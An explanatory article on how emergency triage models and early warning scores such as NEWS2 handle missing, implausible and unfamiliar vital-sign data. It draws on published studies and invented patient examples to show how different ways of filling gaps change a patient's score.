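# Missing, implausible and unfamiliar patient data in clinical triage models

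## What does a triage model need to know, and how can a patient record fall short?

Triage sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care. In most emergency departments, a nurse does this by following a structured protocol rather than attempting a diagnosis, according to the survey *From Triage to Discharge* (2026). The nurse gives each patient an acuity level, usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Countries define these levels differently. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), used in the United States, relies partly on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, staff expect the patient to need. The Australasian Triage Scale instead sets the longest acceptable wait for a doctor.

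A triage model is a scoring rule or software that estimates the same urgency from facts available at arrival. Most of those facts are vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and temperature, often with level of consciousness. Many models add age, mode of arrival and the chief complaint, a brief statement of the patient's main reason for coming. The record is the model's only source of information about the patient. When a value is blank, mistyped or unlike anything in the data its developers used, many systems still return an ordinary-looking result.

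### One patient's path to an acuity level

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman walks in with a cough and a fever. The nurse counts 22 breaths a minute and measures an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 108 mmHg, a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 38.4 °C. The patient is alert.

Not every patient has an early warning score on record. At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, nurses record vital signs for patients they consider at risk of deteriorating. In *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025) found a NEWS2 score on file for 65.7% of the 85,499 first attendances in 2022.

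The readings then have to be entered in the record. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use a system that pulls vital signs automatically from the hospital's computers, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. Typing them in leaves more room for error. MIMIC, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, has 425,087 triage entries, and its documentation page, *The triage table*, warns that some temperatures in the Fahrenheit column may be in Celsius. Staff originally entered every field as free text. When the curators converted the vital signs to numbers, they deleted whatever would not convert easily, so a deleted remark now looks the same as a field left empty. These deletions account for few of the blanks (680 of the 23,415 missing temperatures). The table also doesn't record when the measurements were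 taken.

Before the model runs, preprocessing code checks ranges, fills blanks and rescales numbers. The code for *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) deletes heart rates below 20 or above 250 as implausible and fills blanks with the average of the training patients. These rules would replace the lowest heart rate in the Sheffield sample, 18, with that average, whether the reading came from a patient near death or from a typing error.

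The last step is to convert the model's estimates into a triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes an American tool that estimates three probabilities: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If either of the first two crosses a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. It sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The nurse gets the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and may overrule it. Because thresholds turn probabilities into whole-number levels, a small error in one input can move a patient by a full level or have no effect that the nurse would notice.

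### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind is the early warning score, a points total computed from vital signs. NEWS2 is the version the English health service uses. Its bands, from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), are these:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or less; 25 or more |
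| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Air or oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

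The woman with the cough gets 2 points for her breathing and 1 each for saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, for a total of 6. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more for an emergency one. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) sets time limits for assessing hospital patients whose score is newly raised, with 60 minutes allowed at 5 or 6 and 30 minutes at 7 or above. A 3 on any single measurement also prompts an urgent review, though at a lower level of alert. The total can identify patients that single-measurement alarms would miss, since a patient can reach 12 points without scoring 3 on any measurement.

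The score also requires some medical history. In some patients, many with chronic lung disease, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88–92%. Once a blood test has confirmed the condition, staff switch to a second saturation scale, on which a reading of 90% scores 0 points instead of 3. The college also rules out using NEWS2 for children under 16 and pregnant patients, because their bodies respond differently to illness.

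Even a complete set of vital signs leaves a lot out. NEWS2, for example, has no input for a broken leg. In the Sheffield sample, 164 of 3,990 patients needed time-critical treatment, and Goodacre and colleagues report that 79 of those 164 scored 4 or less on NEWS2. These 79 included 18 of the 21 patients who needed emergency surgery and 9 of the 11 who needed antibiotics for an open fracture.

Statistical and machine-learning models learn their weights from past visits, whereas NEWS2 uses bands set by a committee. These models can use the chief complaint or the medical history, and they can learn that the same reading means different things in a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old. What they learn depends on which patients were in the data.

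Language models work from text, such as a triage note, a written case summary or, in *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models (NLP, LLM, JEPA)* (2025), transcripts of the nurse's interview with the patient. Text has no fixed fields, so a model can accept a note with no blood pressure without raising an error.

### Four faults in a record

A patient record can be missing a value. In MIMIC, 5.5% of triage entries have no temperature and 4.0% have no heart rate. If the nurse had not counted the coughing woman's breaths and the software gave the blank zero points, her total would be 4, below the urgent threshold.

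A value is implausible if a living patient could not have it, or almost certainly does not. A temperature of 38.4 in a Fahrenheit column, for example, would be about 4 °C. Zeros are harder to judge. The Sheffield system gives 3 points to any vital sign entered as zero, and the research team had to check the hospital records to distinguish equipment failures from patients whose blood pressure was too low to record.

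A real value can lie outside the range the model learned from. The lowest patient temperature in the Sheffield sample was 29.1 °C, and only one patient needed active rewarming for hypothermia. A model trained on such records would have almost no examples near 29 °C to learn from. Very sick patients are scarce in larger datasets too. Of the 135,470 visits in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, 1.9% were at triage level 1.

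The hardest fault to spot is a record whose values are each ordinary but whose combination is unfamiliar. A temperature of 38.0 °C and a pulse of 52 both score zero points in NEWS2. But fever usually speeds up the heart, so a training set may hold few adults with both readings. A drug that slows the heart, such as a beta blocker, could explain the combination, but the record would have to list it. A range check would reject the 4 °C reading and might wrongly reject the 29.1 °C one, but it would accept this record. Detecting the fault requires comparing the whole record with the training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

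### Three mechanisms behind an absent value

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. Let R denote the pattern of present and missing values in a record, O the values staff recorded, and M the true values they did not record.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap does not depend on the patient: P(R | O, M) = P(R). A thermometer with a flat battery produces gaps like this if the patients who arrive while it isn't working are no different from the rest.

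Data are *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends only on the recorded values O and not also on the missing values M. Formally, P(R | O, M) = P(R | O), where R indicates which values are missing. Despite the name, such gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose nurses skip the temperature more often in young adults with ankle injuries. If age and complaint are recorded, and the skipping doesn't otherwise depend on the temperature, a model can in principle correct for it.

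Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything in the record. For example, when a blood pressure cuff cannot get a reading because the patient is in shock, the missing value would have been alarmingly low.

Real gaps mix these mechanisms. The Sheffield patients without a score were fairly young (44.5 on average) and often had minor injuries, and only 6.8% were admitted to a hospital bed. This pattern looks like data missing at random. But the nurses were judging who might deteriorate, and they may not have recorded everything that informed their judgement, such as a grey face or a laboured walk. The recorded data alone cannot show which mechanism is at work. The Royal College of Physicians makes a similar practical distinction. It advises that staff who lack the equipment for a measurement should still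 calculate the score and document it as incomplete, but that staff who have the equipment and cannot get a reading should respond immediately.

### Gaps in development, validation and live use

During development, an analyst can drop records that are hard to use, but the model then learns only from patients whose records were complete enough to keep. The benchmark with the heart-rate limits kept only patients with at least one complete set of vital signs. The study of transcribed interviews ended up with 657 of 73,236 visits, mostly because staff had recorded few conversations.

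Validation, the stage at which researchers test a finished model, can repeat the same selection and so hide the problem. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which asked language models to compare pairs of patients from MIMIC, required every triage field to be filled. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) also used fairly complete records, and describes its results as a probable upper bound. Its best model disagreed with the reference acuity level in 25.85% of cases when given the full text and in 29.83% when vital signs were removed. That loss is modest, but the researchers chose what to delete, whereas in a real department information may be missing because of the patient's condition.

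Sometimes an input is missing for the whole validation set. In *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score*, a study of Chinese heart patients, the researchers could not establish who had been on oxygen, so they gave every patient 0 points for it. Anyone who was on oxygen therefore scored 2 points too low. The researchers state that their results do not validate the full score.

A triage system in live use cannot drop an incomplete record, because the patient is in the waiting room. The Sheffield software produces no score until staff have entered every item. Other systems fill in the missing values and proceed. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, point out that the usual methods of handling gaps do not measure how reliable the rest of the record is, so users may trust a prediction from a sparse record as much as one from a full record.

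### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means the opposite. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) estimated how often nurses do each, using 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They compared the assigned level with the treatment the patient later received, and classed 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. This method relies on hindsight, and a nurse who moves a patient with chest pain up the queue may have been right even if the tests come back normal.

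Clinicians usually consider under-triage worse than over-triage because it delays urgent treatment. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, found that under-triaged patients with a tear in the aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer than correctly triaged ones for a scan order and 17.6 minutes longer for an order for heart-slowing drugs. For under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain, the order for blood-pressure drugs came 33.3 minutes later, although the evidence that those drugs help is limited. The triage level made almost no difference for one type of heart attack, probably because these hospitals run a rapid heart tracing under a separate nurse-led protocol. So the harm from a wrong level depends partly on what care the department provides regardless of level.

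Over-triage uses beds, staff and tests on people who could have waited, and in a crowded department sicker patients may wait longer as a result. Reliable cost figures are hard to find. *Association of Sociodemographic Factors With Overtriage, Undertriage, and Value of Care* reported median hospital costs of $16,200 for over-triaged patients and $14,100 for comparable patients, but it studied people who had just had major surgery, not people arriving at an emergency department.

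Developers can build a model to penalise under-triage more heavily than over-triage. Qiang and colleagues calculate the penalty by multiplying the number of levels by which a prediction is wrong by a weight that is larger for under-triage. With weights of 3 and 1, chosen here only for illustration, rating a level 2 patient as level 4 gives a penalty of 6, and the reverse mistake gives a penalty of 2. Choosing the ratio requires a judgement about how many false alarms a department can handle. In Sheffield, using any single 3-point reading as a trigger, in addition to the usual score of 5, would have caught 13 more patients who needed time-critical treatment but raised 183 more false alarms.

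## Why are vital signs missing, and what does their absence say about the patient?

At Albacete General Hospital in Spain, triage nurses record vital signs most often for patients near the middle of the urgency scale. Selva-Medrano, Laredo-Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Nurse-Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, analysed 493,211 visits from 2018 to 2023. Level I is the most urgent. The share of visits with each measurement on record was:

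| Measurement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Level V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 27.3% | 80.2% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 12.4% |
| Heart rate | 26.5% | 68.1% | 65.0% | 31.2% | 10.5% |
| Temperature | 16.2% | 74.0% | 61.9% | 43.1% | 13.4% |
| Oxygen saturation | 5.2% | 12.9% | 13.2% | 3.3% | 1.4% |

Records are sparse for both the most and the least urgent patients, but the least urgent group is far larger. On these percentages, roughly 275,000 visits had no blood pressure on record, and fewer than 400 of those were at level I. A model trained on such data would learn that a missing blood pressure usually goes with a minor problem. That is correct on average, but badly wrong for a few hundred of the sickest patients unless something else in their records shows how sick they are.

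### Causes at both ends of the scale

The most urgent patients may not have their vital signs measured at triage at all. According to the MIMIC documentation, once a patient at the Boston hospital meets the level 1 criteria, for example by being unresponsive or having no pulse, triage stops and staff take the patient straight to a treatment room. In Albacete, triage took 21 seconds on average at level I and 39 seconds at level III. Selva-Medrano and colleagues suspect that staff there put immediate care ahead of electronic documentation, so some of the missing readings may have appeared on a monitor but not been entered in the triage record.

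Sometimes a vital sign is missing because staff could not get a reading. The Korean hospital in *Machine learning-based suggestion for critical interventions* requires vital signs for everyone, including people with minor injuries. The nurse may enter "uncheckable" only when the patient has to go straight in for treatment or when a reading is outside the permitted range. The researchers therefore coded "uncheckable" as abnormal, whereas they would have had to guess what an empty field meant.

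Nurses see little reason to measure vital signs in the patients who seem least ill. *The prediction of 24-h mortality by the respiratory rate and oxygenation index* (Candel, de Groot and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a twisted ankle and a single fracture. Of 315,950 patients at four Dutch emergency departments, 70,732 (22.4%) lacked four or more vital signs. These patients were younger than the rest and less likely to be admitted or to die, much like the Sheffield patients with no NEWS2 score. The researchers excluded them because they judged the values to be missing not at random and did not trust any statistical method to fill them in.

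### Which measurements staff leave out

Among the 245,218 Dutch patients who remained, 19.7% had no respiratory rate and 12.4% had no temperature, while only 1.5% had no systolic blood pressure. A machine can measure blood pressure or pulse, but in most departments someone has to count breaths by watching the patient's chest. *Abnormal vital signs are strong predictors for intensive care unit admission* also draws this contrast between automated measurements and those that depend on staff judgement, and 12.5% of its respiratory rates were missing at triage. In *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system*, 420 of 427 incomplete sets of vital signs lacked the respiratory rate. Missing values were more common than in the Dutch data in *Predicting in-hospital mortality among non-trauma patients based on vital sign changes*, a study of people who came to hospital by ambulance, which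 lacked about half the respiratory rates and 30% of the temperatures.

According to Candel and colleagues, nurses often record a respiratory rate only when they think the patient is critically ill. In patients who seem well, staff may estimate the rate or even make it up, so a recorded rate of 16 may not have been counted.

Blood pressure is the vital sign most likely to be missing in children. *Benefit of BP Measurement in Pediatric ED Patients* explains that the reading needs a cuff of the right size, takes time, and is hard to get from a child who is crying or moving. Poor circulation in children also causes a fast pulse and cold hands and feet before it lowers blood pressure, so staff have other signs to go by.

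Even the most urgent cases often have no recorded blood pressure. In *Red Code Management in a Pediatric Emergency Department*, Bertone, Denina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 934 children whom a hospital in Turin had placed in the highest triage category. Staff recorded a blood pressure for 135 of 808 medical patients and 66 of 126 surgical patients, most of whom had injuries. They recorded the level of consciousness for all but one of the 934 children.

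Rates vary widely between settings:

- In *Pediatric trauma patients in Swedish ambulance services*, crews measured blood pressure in 35.5% of 440 injured children, and less often at ages 1 to 5 than in the other age groups.
- American crews documented it for 70.1% of 298 injured children in *Limitations of Blood Pressure Measurements in Pediatric Trauma Patients During Field Triage*, and less often for those under 10.
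- The researchers behind *An observational study of monitoring of vital signs in children*, set in Kenyan hospitals, stopped collecting blood pressures because fewer than 2% of admission records had one.

Age is therefore a separate cause of missing vital signs, and a two-year-old's blood pressure may be missing only because of the child's age. Urgency still matters. *Prehospital vital sign monitoring in paediatric patients* found that, across all ages of children, ambulance crews were less likely to record a complete set of vital signs for those they had rated non-urgent.

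### What a gap predicts

Among seriously injured patients, missing vital signs predict worse outcomes, even though fairly well patients can have gaps too. *Evaluating the validity of multiple imputation for missing physiological data* used an American register of 230,955 trauma patients. Respiratory rate was missing for 50.3% of those who died in the emergency department, compared with 6.7% of those who went on to an ordinary ward. For systolic blood pressure, the figures were 8.6% and 3.6%.

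*Critically deviating vital signs among patients with non-specific diagnoses* also found that ambulance patients without a clear diagnosis were more likely to die if their vital signs were incomplete. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, their odds of dying within 48 hours were 86.5 times those of patients with normal vital signs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12 to 624, probably because hardly anyone with normal vital signs died, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

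A trauma centre in Bordeaux provides counts detailed enough to compare a blank with each possible answer. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, studied 678 adults who had been in high-speed accidents. Each had a whole-body scan, which helped to establish afterwards that 147 of them were severely injured. One item on the record was whether the patient needed oxygen to keep their saturation above 96%. It was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the others. Rearranging the published counts gives the share of patients who turned out to be severely injured, by what the record contained:

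| Item | Problem recorded | No problem recorded | Nothing recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for oxygen | 18.0% (9 of 50) | 17.8% (90 of 507) | 39.7% (48 of 121) |
| Altered mental status | 39.4% (26 of 66) | 18.0% (98 of 544) | 33.8% (23 of 68) |
| Clotting disorder | 34.5% (19 of 55) | 19.9% (103 of 518) | 23.8% (25 of 105) |

On its own, the recorded answer about oxygen did not help identify severe injuries, but patients whose answer was blank were more than twice as likely to have one. This is informative missingness, which means that the absence of a value is related to the patient's outcome. A blank for mental status was nearly as bad a sign as an abnormal result, but a blank for clotting disorders meant little. Some of these groups are small, and all the patients came from one hospital after a major accident, so the percentages won't apply to patients in an ordinary waiting room.

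The reason for the oxygen gaps is unclear. Catoire and colleagues suggest that an unconscious patient cannot report a clotting disorder, and that staff may skip the oxygen measurement in someone who looks well. But skipping it for that reason would leave more blanks among the lightly injured, and there were more among the severely injured. Perhaps the teams treating the worst injuries were too busy to fill in the field. The blanks were of some use for prediction, since the method that fitted a separate model to each pattern of gaps had the lowest overall error of the three tested.

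The Dutch registry has a similar item, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, which was missing for 49.6% of patients. Candel and colleagues think that staff often left it blank for people breathing ordinary air. A blank in their data therefore probably points to a healthier patient, and a model that had learned this would wrongly treat the same blank in Bordeaux as a sign of better health. The meaning of a blank can also change within one hospital. If staff began measuring oxygen in everyone, the few remaining blanks would have different causes. This kind of change between a model's training and its use is called missingness shift.

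### The nurse's judgement in the record

Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. Staff scored five vital signs by hand on a paper chart, and a total of 4, or 3 points for any one sign, called for an alert. Correct scoring would have raised an alert for 15.1% of the incomplete sets and 7.6% of the complete ones. The true figure for the incomplete sets could be higher, because the researchers could score only the readings staff had recorded.

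However, a third of the "incomplete" sets (1,234 of 3,716) had all five vital signs and lacked only some of the points, so the comparison mixes unrecorded measurements with unfinished scoring. Among sets that warranted an alerting score, staff recorded one less often when the set was incomplete (61.3%, compared with 70.0% for complete sets).

Some of the scoring errors were informative. When staff recorded an alert that the readings didn't justify, the next set of readings justified one 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correctly scored set with no alert. Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff were picking up signs of deterioration that the score left out. It seems likely that staff's impressions of a patient also influence which measurements nurses take, though this study did not test that. If so, a missing measurement can carry information that is nowhere else in the record.

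Staff habits also affect the values that are recorded. Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *A critical assessment of early warning score records in 168,000 patients*, examined 2,835,331 NEWS records from hospital inpatients in and around Copenhagen. Of these, 10% lacked at least one item and 0.2% contained an implausible value. Pulse readings clustered just below 91, the rate at which the score starts to add a point. Certain final digits were suspiciously common in the respiratory rates, pulses and blood pressures.

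Staff typed these values in by hand. Some of the pulses of 90 were presumably rounded down from 92 or 94, but we can't tell from the records how many. A model trained on these values would have learned the rounding as well as the physiology. Pedersen and colleagues warn that findings from such data may not hold in hospitals where devices send readings directly to the record.

### Why published datasets look so complete

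The datasets that researchers use to build triage models have far fewer gaps than Albacete's records. In *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark of 4,041 emergency visits, each core triage field is filled in for at least 94.8% of visits. At a hospital in Luzhou, China, each vital sign was missing for 1.4% to 2.6% of patients (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*).

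Part of the difference may be real, because some hospitals require a full set of vital signs. But the way researchers select patients can also remove missing values before they are counted. Wu and colleagues began with adults who had completed electronic triage and then gone on to observation or hospital care. Patients rushed straight to treatment might not have completed triage, and most people with a minor injury such as a twisted ankle would not have needed further care. The study also excluded 17 visits in which the patient died before or at the end of triage. These rules removed many of the most and least urgent patients, whose vital signs were likely to be missing. The researchers then dropped the 126 patients (5.9%) who still had a missing value, so the final dataset had none.

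Exclusions explain the Dutch figures too. Only 1.5% of patients had no recorded blood pressure, but that figure leaves out the 22.4% with the emptiest records. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) excluded 35,252 visits, or 8.3%, from the Boston data. The reasons included missing vital signs, impossible values such as a temperature of 200 °F, and having no diagnosis code.

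Data processing also creates gaps that were not there at the bedside. The MIMIC curators deleted triage entries that would not convert from text to numbers. *Excellent agreement of Norwegian trauma registry data compared to corresponding data* reports that 11 respiratory rates from hospital were in free text, and that dropping them left 169. Converting entries to numbers discards remarks such as "unable to obtain", which would be among the most useful entries for triage. Range checks add more blanks. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level-Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* treated any value outside preset limits as missing, which makes a typing error look the same as a measurement that nobody took.

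### Missing medical history and race

Gaps in the medical history are harder to count because the record often doesn't show them as blanks. American hospitals keep a problem list of each patient's known conditions. If diabetes is not on the list, the patient may not have it, or nobody may have entered it. Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* that a model receives a zero in both cases. They asked whether such gaps make a triage model less accurate for Black patients than for White patients, as one might expect if Black patients receive more fragmented care.

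The team used TriageGO, which has the same three-outcome design as the American tool described earlier. They trained it on visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and tested it twice on the same patients. The first test used the problem list as it stood at triage, and the second used the fuller list from the end of the visit. The main measure was the AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks patients who have an outcome above those who don't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

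The fuller list raised the AUROC by 0.027 to 0.058, depending on the outcome and the group. For hospital admission, it rose by 0.057 for Black patients and 0.058 for non-Hispanic White patients. On other measures, results changed slightly more for White patients. In this test, the missing entries reduced accuracy somewhat for both groups, with little sign that they widened the gap between them.

The gains may be overstated, because the later list includes conditions that began after triage, such as kidney failure during the stay. The comparison between groups is also limited, because the test could measure only the effect of gaps that someone later filled. If Black patients had more conditions that nobody ever entered, the later list would be missing them too. About 36% of patients in each group had no conditions listed on arrival, but by discharge this had fallen to 24.1% for Black patients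 and 20.4% for White patients. For most of the diagnoses with the greatest influence on the model, staff had added the condition to a larger share of White patients' records. The study also left out everyone without a full set of triage vital signs, so it cannot show whether gaps in those measurements affect the two groups differently.

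## How can filling a gap change a prediction without anyone noticing?

When a vital sign is missing, triage software can either give no result or fill the gap with an estimated or assumed value. Statisticians call the second option imputation. A score based on an imputed value usually looks the same as one from a full record.

Another invented patient has a pulse of 105, a systolic blood pressure of 108 mmHg and a temperature of 38.4 °C. He is alert and breathing room air, but nobody has recorded his respiratory rate or oxygen saturation. His pulse, blood pressure and temperature each add 1 point to his NEWS2 score. If the software counts the two missing readings as normal, his total is 3, too low for an urgent response. If his true readings are 26 breaths a minute and 92%, they add 3 and 2 points, bringing his total to 8, which is high enough for an emergency response.

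The total changes with the number used to fill the gap. The table below applies the NEWS2 bands to each fill, with no range check. It uses two real averages, rounded to whole numbers. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports one for patients on Korean hospital wards, and *Evaluation of missing value handling methods in machine learning* (Kophimai, Nitisiri and colleagues, 2025) reports the other for emergency patients at a Thai hospital.

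| What goes in the gaps | Respiratory rate | Oxygen saturation | NEWS2 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 26 (3 points) | 92% (2 points) | 8 |
| Normal values | 16 (0 points) | 98% (0 points) | 3 |
| Korean ward averages | 20 (0 points) | 97% (0 points) | 3 |
| Thai emergency averages | 21 (2 points) | 98% (0 points) | 5 |
| The number 0 | 0 (3 points) | 0% (3 points) | 9 |
| The code −9 | −9 (3 points) | −9 (3 points) | 9 |
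| The code 999 | 999 (3 points) | 999 (0 points) | 6 |

None of the filled-in values gives a total of 8, although the recorded readings allow any total from 3 to 9. The Thai and Korean averages differ by only one breath a minute, but only the Thai one triggers an urgent response.

### Normal values

In a points score, normal-value imputation adds 0 points, the lowest a measurement can earn, so the total is either right or too low. Software that adds up only the available points has the same effect, even if its programmers never decided to treat missing readings as normal.

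MNSI's *Safety spotlight* (2024), a notice from the programme that investigates maternity safety incidents in England, describes events in which an electronic record system produced an early warning score from an incomplete set of observations. Users could not always tell that the set was incomplete, and in some cases this delayed the escalation of a patient's care. MNSI suggests that hospitals check whether their system produces a score when staff have entered only, say, pulse and blood pressure, and whether it warns them. The notice does not give the number of events or explain how the systems scored the gaps.

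Researchers sometimes make a similar assumption about the triage category itself. Rasouli Panah, Ijadi Maghsoodi and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, modelled the risk of death using 593,673 visits to the emergency department of Waikato Hospital in New Zealand. Where the triage category was missing, they entered 5, the least urgent, because they reasoned that a visit with no formal category most likely did not need urgent attention. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, that it could bias the results if the gaps are informative, and that they did not test an alternative.

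The model's published coefficients show how much the fill could matter for one patient. With everything else equal, the predicted odds of dying in the department are about 224 times lower for category 5 than for category 1 (a difference of 5.41 in the log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its inputs). If a category 1 patient had a predicted risk of 50%, it would fall to 0.4% if the category were missing and filled in as 5. For a patient who belonged in category 2, the predicted odds would be about nine times too low.

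The fill also affects training. Only 19,260 visits in the final data are in category 5, including the filled ones. If some of the patients whose category was filled in were very ill, the model will have learned too high a risk for patients who truly belong in category 5. IMPACT is a tool for reviewing past visits, and it uses the length of stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. A version for live triage would need a better rule for patients whom staff rush to treatment before anyone enters a category.

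### When a normal value works well

Filling a gap with a normal value can be reasonable if the gap reflects a clinician's decision. Sim and colleagues studied VC-MAES, a commercial deep-learning model that estimates the risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death within six hours. The model requires age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature. It can also use oxygen saturation, a coma score and 11 laboratory results. If one of these is missing, the software uses the last recorded value or, if there isn't one, a standard normal value.

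The researchers tested the model on 6,039 stays on general wards at one Korean hospital. An event occurred in 217 of them (3.6%). They varied what the model received and measured how well it ranked the patients:

| Data given to VC-MAES | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age and the required vital signs, with normal values for everything else | 0.896 |
| All recorded data, with the software's usual fills | 0.918 |
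| All recorded data, with missing laboratory results drawn at random from near the average | 0.883 |
| All recorded data, with gaps filled by multiple imputation | 0.827 |

The version of multiple imputation used here predicts each missing value from the other columns in turn. It is more sophisticated than inserting a normal value, but it performed worst. For comparison, the older NEWS score reached 0.797.

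The random draws mainly raised the scores of patients who were doing well. The average risk score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100 among patients with no event, but barely changed among those with an event (52.6 and 52.8). At a threshold that caught 80% of events, the false alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 21.7%.

This is probably because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was missing in 83.3% of stays without an event and 7.4% of stays with one. From the same counts, an event occurred in 0.3% of stays with no lactate result (16 of 4,866) and 17.1% of stays with one (201 of 1,173). Filling gaps with the average from tested patients also makes untested patients look ill. Even among patients with no event, the average C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was 2.8 mg/dL, well above the normal limit of 0.8.

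The team trained two smaller models to check that the ordering of tests was informative in itself. One used only age and the required vital signs and had an AUROC of 0.831. The other also used a yes-or-no input for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but no test results, and had an AUROC of 0.849.

The comparison between fills has two weaknesses. The developers probably trained VC-MAES with normal values in the gaps, so any other fill would have given it unfamiliar inputs. Seven of the thirteen authors also worked for the company that makes it. However, the random draws did worse despite having an unfair advantage. The researchers used separate averages for patients with and without an event, and no live system would have that information.

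The study offers little support for assuming that a missing vital sign is normal at triage. It included only patients with a full set of the required vital signs, so most of the filled values were laboratory results. Doctors may skip a lactate test because a patient looks well, but a nurse may miss a respiratory rate because the patient is too ill to wait. Consciousness was the one exception, because the hospital assessed it only in intensive care. The researchers gave every ward patient a full coma score, so both VC-MAES and NEWS would have scored a confused patient as alert.

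### Zeros

The effect of filling a gap with zero depends on the stage at which the zero enters the calculation. In a points score, entering zero *points* treats the missing vital sign as normal, but entering a *reading* of zero adds the maximum 3 points for every vital sign in the example. The example patient's total is 3 with zero points and 9 with zero readings.

In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the same fill value can raise or lower the predicted risk, depending on which input is missing. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a bad outcome for each breath per minute and subtracts 0.1 for each percentage point of oxygen saturation. Entering 0 instead of the man's true breathing rate of 26 divides his predicted odds by about 13, while entering 0 instead of his true saturation of 92% multiplies them by almost 10,000.

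Developers often rescale the inputs before filling gaps, which changes the meaning of zero again. If the scale measures distance from the average, filling with zero is the same as filling with the average. Another common method, min–max scaling, sets the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. Kophimai and colleagues rescaled their data this way before filling the gaps, so their "zero imputation" replaced each missing saturation or respiratory rate with the lowest value in the dataset for that measurement.

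### Averages, earlier readings and similar patients

Filling gaps with the training average moves every incomplete record towards the middle, which usually makes a very sick patient look better and can make a healthy one look worse. This method is the default in the linear models of H2O, an open-source machine-learning library, according to its *Missing Values* documentation. The average also depends on which patients staff chose to measure. If nurses count breaths mainly in people who look ill, as the Dutch researchers suspected, the average will be too high for everyone else.

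Carrying the last recorded value forward assumes that the patient hasn't changed, so the score will be too low for someone who is getting worse and too high for someone who is recovering. If an ambulance crew had recorded 20 breaths a minute and a saturation of 96% for the man with the fever, carrying those values forward would give him a NEWS2 total of 3. Readings of 28 breaths and 90% would give him 9. Many patients arrive with no earlier reading, so the software needs a second rule for them.

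Nearest-neighbour imputation finds patients with similar recorded values and fills the gap with the average of their readings. For this man, it would use others with a fever and a fast pulse. If five such patients had respiratory rates of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 30, the filled-in value would be 22.8, which rounds to 23 and scores 2 points. That is closer to his true rate than a normal value would be, but averaging still pulls the estimate away from the extremes.

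A related method, MissForest, predicts each missing value with a large set of decision trees. Both methods can learn only from patients whose readings staff recorded. If staff never count the sickest patients' breaths, the filled-in breathing rate will tend to be too low for the next patient like them.

### Built-in branches for missing values

Some models accept gaps without a separate filling step. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether the respiratory rate is above 24. A patient with no recorded rate fits neither branch, so the software needs a rule for where to send them. XGBoost, a widely used library that combines many small trees, learns during training which branch to use for missing values, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

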